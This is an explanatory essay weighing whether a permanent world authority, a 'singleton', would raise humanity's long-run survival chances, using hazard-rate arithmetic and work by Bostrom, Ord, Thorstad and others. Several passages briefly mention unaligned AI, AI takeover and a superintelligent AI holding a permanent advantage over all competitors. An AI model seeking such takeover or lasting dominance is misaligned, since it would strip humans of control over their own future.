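# Would a stable singleton maximize humanity's long-run chance of survival?

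## What a singleton is and what the survival argument claims

A singleton is a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The opposite of a singleton is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers have no authority above them, as is the case with sovereign states today.

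Singletons matter to the study of human extinction because a permanent one could perhaps bring the risk of extinction close to zero, partly by ending the wars and arms races that produce much of it. A multipolar world may run some risk of extinction every century, and even a small risk, repeated for long enough, makes extinction nearly certain. If survival matters more than anything else, humanity should therefore accept a singleton, even one whose values are worse than those of the world it replaces. Writers use the terms in each step of this argument slightly differently, which causes some of the disagreement about its conclusion.

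### Bostrom's definition

According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, a singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilization were within reach. Many singletons could exist in the same universe, though, provided they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

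A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, if no other entity were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. Bostrom also includes cases with no ruler. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, they would together count as a single agency in his broad sense. A self-enforcing moral code could also qualify. Suppose its followers must give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people follow the code and can check who else does, the holdouts gain by joining, and the code may become universal. It would amount to a singleton if it prescribed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the world.

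A singleton can contain many different agents who pursue their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could set its goals. It could also be a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise goes almost unnoticed in daily life. World government in the ordinary sense is therefore only one of many types of singleton. According to Bostrom, all of them can solve global coordination problems, in which parties acting independently bring about a result that they would all rather avoid. His first example, an arms race in weapons powerful enough to cause extinction, is the most important one for the survival argument.

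A singleton need not be permanent. Bostrom suggests only that one might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies allowed it to stop internal challengers from emerging. How safe a singleton would be is also less clear than it looks. It seems better to read its power to prevent any threat to its own existence as power over rivals, and to leave open whether it could also avert pandemics, laboratory accidents and its own mistakes. Taken literally, that power would rule out extinction by definition, since whatever destroyed civilization would presumably destroy its government too. The question would then become whether any real order could qualify as a singleton.

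Bostrom says a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and warns that if one goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one.

### Hazard rates and cumulative survival

The hazard rate is the chance that civilization goes extinct in a given century if it has survived until then. Here, h is the hazard rate of the multipolar world and s is that of the singleton. The cumulative survival probability is the chance of surviving every century up to some date, which is the product of the chances of surviving each century in turn.

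Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the existential risk of the present century at one in six in his book *The Precipice*, and explained the figure to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. If that were the hazard rate in every century, humanity's chance of survival would be about 83% over one century, 69% over two, 48% over four and 16% over ten. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, do the same calculation but give the result as an 84% risk over a thousand years. A singleton with a hazard rate of one in a thousand per century would have a 99% chance of lasting through the same ten centuries.

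The one in six is a personal judgement, as Ord acknowledges. It already allows for some effort to reduce the risk. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if the world mostly carried on ignoring these dangers, his figure would be about one in three. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judges that nuclear risk has risen since he made the estimate, and that the existential risk from climate change has fallen because the most extreme warming now looks less likely.

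The constant rate is a simplification, and Ord does not assume it. He thinks a period as dangerous as this one can last only a handful of centuries, because humanity will either fail during it or get the risk under control. The second possibility is close to the time of perils hypothesis, according to which extinction risk is high now but will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the risk could fall this way without a singleton, the case for having one would be much weaker.

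### Extinction, existential catastrophe and lock-in

The calculation above treated Ord's figure as the chance of extinction, but strictly it covers the wider category of existential catastrophe, which means extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for a good future. Ord was estimating the chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, "or something similar".

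The wider category exists because, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, analysts of these risks worry at least as much about outcomes that would be similarly bad but leave people alive. One of her examples is an oppressive totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people live in very poor conditions. Another is a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller population survives at subsistence level and advanced civilization never returns.

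Extinction is inevitable in the end, if only through the heat death of the universe, so it counts as a catastrophe only if it is premature. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* also need not be a disaster if descendants or successors with the same morally important capacities take its place. Greaves therefore thinks the best definition of such a catastrophe in terms of extinction would refer to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

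A lasting tyranny is also a case of lock-in. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) defines lock-in as civilization entering a state it will almost certainly never leave, or passing a point after which it will drift into such a state. Values, institutions and distributions of power can all become locked in. The outcome may be good, bad or middling, so lock-in and existential catastrophe overlap but are not the same. A stable singleton locks in a distribution of power, whatever its values are.

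### Ways of ranking the options

A survival-first rule ranks options first by the probability of survival and only then by how good the surviving future is. The narrowest example, which MacAskill and Assadi named Max-PS, is to maximize the probability that human-originating civilization survives. Bostrom's better-known rule of thumb, Maxipok, is broader. Under it, people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi reject both rules as general guides.

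The usual alternative is expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. MacAskill and Assadi show how far this can depart from Maxipok by imagining that small terrorist groups have gained bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would eliminate the 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilization at all future times by 5%. A follower of Maxipok would choose the world government, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe. But rejecting the government has the higher expected value, because a 99% chance of the better future is worth 99% of that future's value, while a certainty of the worse one is worth 95%.

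Let v be the value of a century in the multipolar world and w the value of a century under the singleton. The break-even quality is the share of v that w must reach for the two options to have equal expected value. In the case above it is 99%, so a singleton that preserved 99.5% of the value would be worth having, but one that preserved 95% would not. The risk in this example lasts for only one century. The survival argument concerns a risk that recurs every century, which lowers the break-even quality, possibly by a lot.

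### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the survival argument goes as follows.

1. In a multipolar world the hazard rate h persists: it does not fall towards zero, however long the world lasts.
2. A stable singleton would have a hazard rate s near zero, and would keep it there.
3. The transition risk q, the one-time chance that the attempt to create a singleton itself ends in extinction, is small compared with the risk that the singleton would remove.
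4. When the probability of survival and the quality of the future pull apart, survival should come first.
5. Humanity should therefore accept a stable singleton, even if its values are worse than those of the multipolar world.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical claims about how rival powers behave over very long periods, what a permanent authority could prevent, and how dangerous the transition to one would be. The evidence for all three must be indirect, since nobody has observed a singleton. Writers sympathetic to one of these premises often hold a weaker version than the argument needs. Jebari and Adler, for instance, argue that a world system of governance would reduce most of the extinction risks in the literature, but they allow that it may not bring the total risk to zero. Their category is also broader than Bostrom's. It ranges from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a world state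 with a monopoly on force, and the looser unions would not be singletons. On the transition, Bostrom notes that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky where opposing powers are strong, and that trying to prevent one could sometimes be risky too.

Premise 4 is an ethical claim, so no forecast could establish it. It also assumes that survival is worth having, which Greaves observes is controversial. Some views in population ethics do not clearly imply that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and views that give strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to support that claim. The conclusion's last clause, about worse values, depends on this premise. Someone who accepts the empirical premises but rejects the ethical one has good reason to think a singleton safer, but still has to ask what would be given up for that safety.

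### Which catastrophes the hazard rate counts

The argument changes considerably depending on which outcomes the hazard rate includes. If h and s cover every existential catastrophe, then the creation of a permanent singleton with terrible values counts as one. The forum post *Singleton* claims that a single world government would help with most of the large existential risks, but that a stable tyrannical one, supported by mass surveillance, would itself be an existential risk. If such outcomes are included, the conclusion can cover only singletons whose values are somewhat, but not drastically, worse, like the one in the bioweapons case.

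If h and s instead count only extinction, a cruel regime that keeps civilization going for a million years is a complete success, and the conclusion applies to singletons however bad their values are. The argument has its full force only on this narrow count, which fits Max-PS, while Maxipok fits the wide one.

The familiar risk estimates do not fit the narrow count. Jebari and Adler correctly quote Ord's one in six as a probability of extinction or irreversible social collapse, but then compound it and call the result "extinction risk". Thorstad makes the same step openly in *High risk, low reward*. One of the three assumptions in what he calls the Simple Model is that all existential risks are risks of human extinction, so that nothing of value follows a catastrophe. This is reasonable in a model of how much reducing risk is worth, but in an argument about whether to accept permanent rule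 under bad values, it assumes away the outcome in dispute.

The difference in the numbers could be large. The biggest single item in Ord's estimate is unaligned artificial intelligence, at one in ten, which he described to Wiblin and colleagues as the chance of losing control of the future. MacAskill and Assadi point out that an AI takeover would not end human-originating civilization in the sense that Max-PS uses, even if every human being died. Subtracting that item, which is crude but good enough for a rough idea, lowers the risk per century from one in six to about one in fifteen. The chance of surviving ten centuries then rises from 16% to about 50%. The lower rate still includes some collapses that would leave survivors. If it held indefinitely, though, the chance of lasting a hundred centuries would be about one in a thousand.

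## The arithmetic of constant risk

The survival argument looks strongest if each world's risk stays the same from century to century. Anyone who chooses values for h, s and q can then use two short formulas to calculate which world is more likely to reach a given date.

### When the singleton pulls ahead

Let T be the number of centuries from now. The multipolar world gets through all of them with probability

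`(1 − h)^T`

The singleton must first come into being without causing extinction, which has probability 1 − q, and must then survive its own hazard rate in every century. Its chance is

`(1 − q)(1 − s)^T`

This places the whole transition at the start, as though it took no time. It also ignores that the attempt could fail and leave the multipolar world as it was.

The singleton starts behind because of the transition risk, but it loses less in each century that follows. It catches up when the two probabilities are equal. Dividing both by (1 − s)^T gives 1 − q = ((1 − h)/(1 − s))^T, and taking logarithms gives the crossover date, in centuries:

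`T* = ln(1 − q) / ln((1 − h)/(1 − s))`

Suppose that h is 1%, s is 0.01% and q is 50%. These values are only illustrative, but h and q are chosen to be unfavorable to the singleton. A hazard rate of 1% is far below the one in fifteen that remained after subtracting AI from Ord's estimate, and a 50% chance of killing everyone is a terrible risk for any political project. The value of s corresponds roughly to Ord's estimate of the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century, which *High risk, low reward* reports as one in ten thousand, or 0.01%. A singleton with that hazard rate might have ended every danger that people create while doing nothing about asteroids and supervolcanoes.

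With these numbers, the crossover comes after about 7,000 years, when each world has just under a 50% chance of survival. The gap then grows quickly.

| Years from now | Multipolar world survives | Singleton survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.004% | 45% |
| 1 million | effectively zero | 18% |
| 10 million | effectively zero | 0.002% |

Seven thousand years is longer than civilization has existed so far, and at any earlier date the multipolar world is more likely to have survived. The people who attempt to create a singleton, and their descendants for a couple of hundred generations, would be safer without the attempt, so the case for a singleton depends entirely on survival after that.

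The crossover date depends strongly on h. If the multipolar world's hazard rate were one in six per century, the singleton would pull ahead in under 400 years; at 0.1% per century, it would take about 77,000 years. The transition risk, q, matters much less than one might expect. Raising q from 50% to 90% moves the crossover to about 23,000 years, and raising it to 99% moves it to about 46,000. So someone who cared only about whether humanity was still around in a million years would accept a 99% chance of extinction in the transition. Humanity's overall chance of surviving that long would be about 0.4%, still far higher than in the multipolar world.

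### How near to zero the risk must be

A singleton that faces a constant 0.01% risk of destruction per century will almost certainly be destroyed within ten million years. If the risk is constant, making it smaller delays extinction but does not prevent it.

A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier forum version of Thorstad's paper, found it absurd that, in the model, a constant risk of 0.01% per century would leave humanity practically no chance of lasting ten billion years. Thorstad replied that in most models a civilization has some chance of surviving forever only if its risk keeps falling fast enough.

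Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows how demanding a long future is. He starts from a calculation by Bostrom, who supposed that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, or about 10^16 lives. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. The reduction sounds small, but it applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million; solving the equation gives 1.8.)

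An even chance of lasting a billion years would require a hazard rate of about one in 14 million per century. That is more than a thousand times lower than the singleton's rate in the example, and it leaves no room for natural risks of the size Ord estimates. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* distinguishes reducing risks from virtually eliminating them, since advanced AI might predict supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts, or soften their effects, and still be unable to prevent them completely. The example's singleton has a good chance of lasting 100,000 years but almost no chance of lasting a billion, so how close s must be to zero depends on how long a future the argument considers.

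### The Simple Model and the break-even quality

Survival probabilities leave out how good the surviving centuries are. The easiest way to include this is the Simple Model, which *High risk, low reward* takes from Ord. It assumes that every century has the same value v and carries the same risk r, and that nothing of value follows a catastrophe. The first century contributes v if civilization gets through it, which has probability 1 − r. The second contributes v with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum of this series:

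`V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r`

At a risk of 20% per century the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

In the running example, the multipolar world's future is worth 99v. The singleton's would be worth 9,999w if it were certain to come into being safely, and the 50% transition risk halves that to about 5,000w. The two are equal when w is about 2% of v. In general, the break-even quality is

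`w/v = s(1 − h) / (h(1 − q)(1 − s))`

which is very close to s/(h(1 − q)) when both hazard rates are small.

In MacAskill and Assadi's bioweapons case, where the danger lasted only one century, the break-even quality was 99%. When the risk is constant, someone who maximizes expected value would accept a singleton that destroyed 97% of the value of every future century, even though trying to create it had a 50% chance of killing everyone.

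So someone who rejects Max-PS and Maxipok in favour of ordinary expected value still faces most of the pressure to accept a far worse world, as long as both hazard rates are constant. But a follower of Max-PS who looks far enough ahead would accept the singleton however low its quality, while a maximizer of expected value would refuse it if w were below 2%. If w were negative, meaning that life under the singleton was worse than nothing, a longer future would only add to the loss, and no difference in hazard rates could make the singleton worth having on expected value.

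Expected value is also more sensitive to the transition risk. If q is 90%, the break-even quality rises to about 10%, and if q is 99%, the singleton would have to be almost exactly as good as the multipolar world. Someone who cares only about survival in a million years would still take the gamble at 99%, even if the singleton's values were dreadful.

The 2% figure also requires counting value very far into the future. If the count stops after 100,000 years, the break-even quality is about 21%. If it stops after 10,000, the singleton has to be about a quarter better than the multipolar world to break even, even though by then it is more likely to have survived. This is because the multipolar world was more likely to still exist for most of those 10,000 years, and expected value includes the value from those years. If the two worlds were equally good, the singleton's total expected value would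 not catch up until about 16,000 years had passed.

### What reducing risk is worth

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad instead uses the Simple Model to challenge the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and in particular the idea that high risk strengthens the case for reducing it. If an action cuts the risk in the present century by a fraction f and leaves all later centuries unchanged, it is worth fv, which can never exceed v, the value of one century. Even making this century perfectly safe adds only one century's value, because civilization then faces the same hazards a hundred years later. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth the same as halving it from 2% to 1%, because the action is more likely to prevent a catastrophe in the more dangerous world, but the future it saves can be expected to be shorter.

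Reducing the risk in all centuries at once is worth more:

`(f/(1 − f)) × (v/r)`

If r is 20%, cutting it by 10% in every century adds five-ninths of a century to the value of the future, and cutting it by 90% adds 45 centuries. Thorstad considers 45 modest, and it is compared with the astronomical figures he is arguing against. But choosing between two world orders means comparing their futures, and a 90% cut raises the value of the future from 4 centuries to 49. If a singleton could achieve that with no transition risk, its future would be as valuable as the multipolar one even if each century were only about 8% as good.

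His result about high risk does not remove the pressure either. The break-even quality depends on the ratio of s to h, and hardly at all on how dangerous the world is initially. A singleton that cut the hazard rate by 99% but carried a 50% chance of extinction would have a break-even quality of about 2%, whether the starting rate was 1% or one in six. In a more dangerous world, less is at stake in total, but the singleton's relative advantage is roughly the same.

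The formula's value has no upper limit as f approaches 1. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that eliminating existential risk for all future time would have infinite value on this model, but adds that he knows of no proposed intervention that could do it. According to the survival argument, a singleton could do it, and Matthew Rendall suggests this directly in his reply to Thorstad, *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024). He agrees that it is not enough to remove some risks while others persist, or to suppress risks only for a while. But a benign singleton, in the form of a superintelligent AI with a permanent advantage over all competitors, might suppress them for good. Rendall thinks one could reasonably assign a 5% or 10% probability that something, whether a singleton, space settlement or an unforeseen development, will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked where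 the number came from, he said it was just his subjective judgement.

Thorstad does not argue against this possibility. In another footnote, he sets aside the idea that AI might end the dangerous period by placing civilization under a single entity able to manage existential risks, because he considers the questions it raises too difficult for one paper. His doubts about lasting risk reduction therefore do not cover the most important candidate for achieving it. However, Rendall's singleton is benign, and the survival argument also covers singletons that are not. The Simple Model represents that difference only through w.

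Infinite value is a poor reason to want a singleton. If s were exactly zero, the break-even quality would also be zero, and even the smallest chance of success would justify any risk of extinction in the attempt. Thorstad warns that humanity may be unable to produce infinite value, since it can reach only a finite amount of space. He also notes that tiny chances of infinite gains could outweigh everything else in every decision, and that decision theory for infinite values remains unsettled. The argument is worth taking seriously only in its finite version, where s is small but above zero.

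### The assumptions that carry the result

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán replaces the Simple Model with a general formula in which each period has its own risk and value. The expected value of the future is still a sum over periods, but the chance of reaching any one of them is now the product of many different survival chances. This formula gives the break-even quality of 2% in a very special case.

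One condition is that h never changes. Rendall illustrates how much this matters with the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. That gives humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a century, which he finds plausible if depressing. It also gives less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand years, which he finds much too low. The second figure follows from the first only if the rate stays the same. If the rate fell fast enough, the multipolar world's chance of survival would level off, possibly above the singleton's, and there might be no crossover.

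The singleton's low risk must also be permanent. On the Simple Model, removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth only N centuries. Suppose the example's singleton were as good as the multipolar world but eventually collapsed, and the old hazard rate returned. It would have to last about 10,000 years just to make up for the transition. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today to combat risk will have descendants millions of years from now. But MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that values and institutions locked in this century could shape civilization indefinitely.

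The formulas also treat centuries as independent. Another commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* pointed out that they are not, because worlds that survive the next 79 centuries are mostly worlds that were less dangerous than they seemed. The 80th century is therefore probably safer than the first estimate implied. The commenter compared this to forecasting a sports season. If a team expected to win 30% of its games wins more than half, it was probably better than people thought, and a forecaster who treats every game as a separate 30% chance will badly underestimate how often such seasons happen.

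The last assumption is that every century has the same value, which Thorstad himself called "bonkers" in the same discussion. The effect of dropping it depends on which world improves. If value grows steadily in both, so that the tenth century is ten times as good as the first, survival into the distant future matters even more, and the break-even quality falls from 2% to about 0.02%. If only the multipolar world improves in this way, its future is worth about 9,900v, where v is now the value of its first century, against 5,000w for the singleton. Every century under the singleton would then have to be about twice as good as the multipolar world's first century to break even.

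## Why a multipolar world might stay dangerous

The survival argument works only if the multipolar world's hazard rate stays well above zero for thousands of years. Those who expect the hazard to last cite features of a divided world that would keep producing new dangers or prevent it from dealing with old ones. A list of present dangers cannot establish that the hazard will last, because humanity might deal with each of them in turn.

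### Problems that rivals may be unable to solve

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom lists several problems that may have no solution while power at the highest level is divided among many independent agencies. In an arms race, every power might be safer if all of them stopped, but a power that stops alone is vulnerable to the rest. A race to colonize space poses a similar problem. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts that without a singleton the colonizers would burn up the resources they were racing to reach. One state or small group could also gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm or dispossess everyone else. Evolution under competition could lead civilization to a terrible outcome, and only a singleton could deliberately change which traits succeed.

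Apart from the arms race, these dangers would mainly waste or spoil the future, so they add much less to a hazard rate that counts only extinction. The risk of one party gaining a decisive lead is also an awkward argument for a singleton, because that party might become one. Bostrom answers that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more equally.

### The urn of inventions

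Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of gray. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck and notes that a ball cannot be put back once drawn.

His main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough. Any inventive science student would soon have been able to destroy a city, and no government could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from circulation. Physicists could not have known which of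 these worlds they lived in before they did the research.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns. The world also has no dependable way to solve coordination problems that touch vital national interests. People's motives vary widely too. Many people act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

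Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a world could be vulnerable.

| Bostrom's name for the example | What goes wrong | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Preventive policing in every state |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states have strong incentives to use devastating weapons | Global governance |
| Worse global warming | Very many actors each gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to devastation | Global governance, usually with ordinary law enforcement |
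| Surprising strangelets | A technology carries a hidden risk that its users misjudge | Greater caution by everyone able to use it |

The "safe first strike" case shows that the risk of war can depend heavily on technical details. Missile submarines were stabilizing during the Cold War because neither side could expect to destroy the other's fleet in an opening attack. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had reason to strike first, if only because it feared the other would.

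Hidden risks, by contrast, do not depend on rivalry. Bostrom defines them as risks that the people in charge would take even if they were well coordinated, because they mistakenly believed the benefits outweighed the danger. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, for example, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. A singleton could make such errors too, so they belong in its hazard rate s as well as in h.

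The hypothesis also has a threshold for devastation far below extinction. Bostrom counts anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He chose this threshold because preventing disasters of this size could already outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance or world government. He defines a separate version for existential catastrophe but does not rely on it. A civilization that lost 15% of its people every few centuries would suffer terribly, but it might still last a very long time. The vulnerable world hypothesis could therefore be true even if the risk of extinction stayed low.

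A vulnerability need not be permanent. It lasts until affordable protection appears or people lose the ability to use the technology behind it.

### What Bostrom concludes about surveillance and world government

Bostrom argues that a general solution would need both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He thinks that halting all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. If mass destruction became easy, changing people's motives would not help much, since a single determined person might be enough to cause it. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce that risk by only 5% or 10%.

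To show what effective policing might involve, Nick Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI software watches for suspicious activity and passes it to human officers. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. But surveillance within states would not stop wars between them, and could make them worse, because the bloodiest wars in history depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

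Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He says it gives a reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He does not say whether that reason outweighs the drawbacks of these measures, which he says include the risk of totalitarianism.

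The powers he has in mind are also limited. They would have to be sufficient to suppress acts that almost everybody condemns and to prevent wars and arms races between great powers, but they need not extend to most other matters. A singleton would also control taxation and territory, which is much more than the hypothesis requires, but he notes that one dominant superpower able to impose order in an emergency would be enough.

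He also argues against waiting until a black ball appears. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A worldwide surveillance system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery in biology might leave only days to respond.

No one knows whether the urn contains a black ball. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts that hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to arise, even without new policing or governance. He takes both seriously and sees a range of positions between them. He argues that simple recipes for ruin could exist even if nobody and nothing has stumbled on one so far, because random processes explore only a tiny part of what is possible,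 whereas people who understand the science can search deliberately. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, and would think one impossible until they learned enough chemistry to burn everything around them.

### How risk grows with the number of actors

Suppose that each of n actors independently has a probability p of causing a disaster. The chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of disaster is

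`1 − (1 − p)^n`

The risk of catastrophe grows as more people gain the means to cause one, even if each person is very unlikely to do so. If each actor has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 0.001% with ten actors, about 1% with ten thousand, and about 63% with a million.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) models how long a civilization lasts when each of n actors has an annual probability p of ending it. The civilization's chance of surviving y years is (1 − p)^(ny), and its median lifespan is about 0.7/(np) years. Sotos puts n at about two for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilization to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, each leader's annual probability of ending it could be no higher than 0.035%.

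Biotechnology could greatly raise n. Sotos searched the biomedical database PubMed for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million authors' names, nearly 180,000 of them on five or more articles. Most of these people could not engineer a dangerous organism today, but he thinks a few innovations could quickly raise n to 10,000. If each of those 10,000 people had a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilization, civilization's median lifespan would be about 700 years. That is a risk of roughly 9.5% per century, between Ord's one in six and the one in fifteen that remains after subtracting AI. If hospitals one day employed a million people to engineer viruses for patients, p would have to be one in a billion to keep the risk at that level.

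Sotos has some data for n but none for p, and the result depends on their product, so a reader could get almost any hazard rate by choosing p. He also models the loss of the ability to communicate across interstellar space, which far more people could cause than could cause extinction. The choice of endpoint matters a lot. In an earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos describes, each of ten billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a pathogen that kills half the population on average, yet civilization lasts 8,000 years on average before extinction. It probably lasts that long because each attack also reduces the number of possible attackers.

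The survival argument depends most on n and p staying constant, which Sotos admits is unlikely. Defensive technology could reduce n, the number of capable actors, but he argues that each new method of attack may need its own defense. A million possible methods, each taking a year to counter, would then keep civilization exposed for a million years. If n instead grew by 1% a year, a median lifespan of 600 years would fall below 200.

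Uncertainty about the true values, however, raises the estimated chance of survival. If np is certainly 0.001 per year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 0.005%. But if np is equally likely to be 0.002 or zero, which has the same average, the chance is about 50%, because the risk may be zero.

In Sotos's model of biotechnology, n is the number of people with access to the technology, so merging the world's governments into one would not change it. A singleton would reduce this risk only if it also controlled who had access or monitored the people who had it.

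### Good intentions are not enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that even a group whose members all want what is best for everyone will act too often if each member can act alone. In one of their examples, twenty nations are each able to cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen judge it unwise, but one disagrees and goes ahead, which affects the whole world.

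"The Unilateralist's Curse" describes a model in which any one agent can launch an initiative alone. Nobody knows the initiative's true value, so each agent estimates it with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty. The same logic applies when any one agent can block something good, as the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can with their vetoes. A divided world may therefore take too many dangerous steps and adopt too few protective ones.

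Bostrom and colleagues suggest remedies that do not require a singleton, although this problem seems to favour one. Agents can share information, demand stronger evidence before acting alone, or agree to follow a majority vote. In 1974, American microbiologists voluntarily paused recombinant DNA research until a conference could settle on safety guidelines. On the model's assumptions, five independent agents who respect a majority vote would go ahead with the bad initiative about 3% of the time, compared with 16% for a singleton that relies on one judgement. A singleton could, however, make everyone comply. Bostrom and colleagues concede that lone dissenters may have done more good than harm in the past.

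### How a world system of governance would reduce the risk

Jebari and Adler think most of the danger comes from relations between great powers. They argue that only a war between such powers is likely to involve enough nuclear weapons to threaten extinction through a nuclear winter. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan with their present arsenals would probably not be large enough. A world system of governance would make great-power war less likely, along with the epidemics that follow destructive wars, as influenza did after the First World War.

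Competition for security is dangerous even without war, because governments that fear falling behind take risks with their own weapons. The Soviet Union could produce up to 90 tons of weaponized smallpox, and one of its facilities accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979. Jebari and Adler expect a similar disregard for safety in a race to develop AI, and think a system of world governance would remove much of the pressure behind it.

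The remaining benefits of a singleton come from cooperation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries hoarded protective equipment, withheld important data and spread false claims about one another's vaccines. Such failures could be disastrous in a much deadlier pandemic. A world authority could also penalize countries that leave the cost of cutting emissions to others, and it could make some protective technologies safe to build. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the risk of extinction in a world without trust, presumably because whoever controls it could also steer an asteroid towards Earth. Finally, governments could spend part of their military budgets, which totaled $2.4 trillion in 2023, on other things.

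On this account, terrorists and small conflicts are unlikely to cause destruction on the scale of extinction. In Sotos's model and Bostrom's example of easy nukes, however, individuals could become that dangerous. The disagreement affects what kind of world order would help. If the danger comes from a handful of states, a union that keeps peace among them would remove most of it, but peace between states would not be enough if the danger comes from thousands of people with laboratory skills.

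### Why international relations theory might predict unity

Jebari and Adler find predictions of a world system of governance in three schools of thought about international relations.

Realists hold that states seek security above all because there is no authority above them. After 1945, some realists concluded that nuclear weapons made this arrangement untenable. James Burnham argued in 1947 that the bomb would either destroy civilization or lead to a world empire with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Daniel Deudney, a more recent realist, rejects a world state. He proposes that states restrain one another through shared institutions, so that several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use the most destructive weapons.

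Constructivists give more weight to ideas such as honour and recognition. Alexander Wendt argues that people and states struggle to be recognized as equals, sometimes making themselves less secure. In his view, recognition that others can withdraw at any time does not satisfy them, and only a world state could guarantee it. He considers such a state inevitable and guesses that it will take about 200 years to form.

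Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until war becomes practically impossible, as it has within the European Union. Jebari and Adler point to world trade, which grew from about 25% of global output in 1972 to 63% in 2022. Fifty years of growth is weak evidence for a forecast about centuries, and the spread of democracy is not assured. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two until 2040. But the same experts gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two more would join them if AI progresses rapidly.

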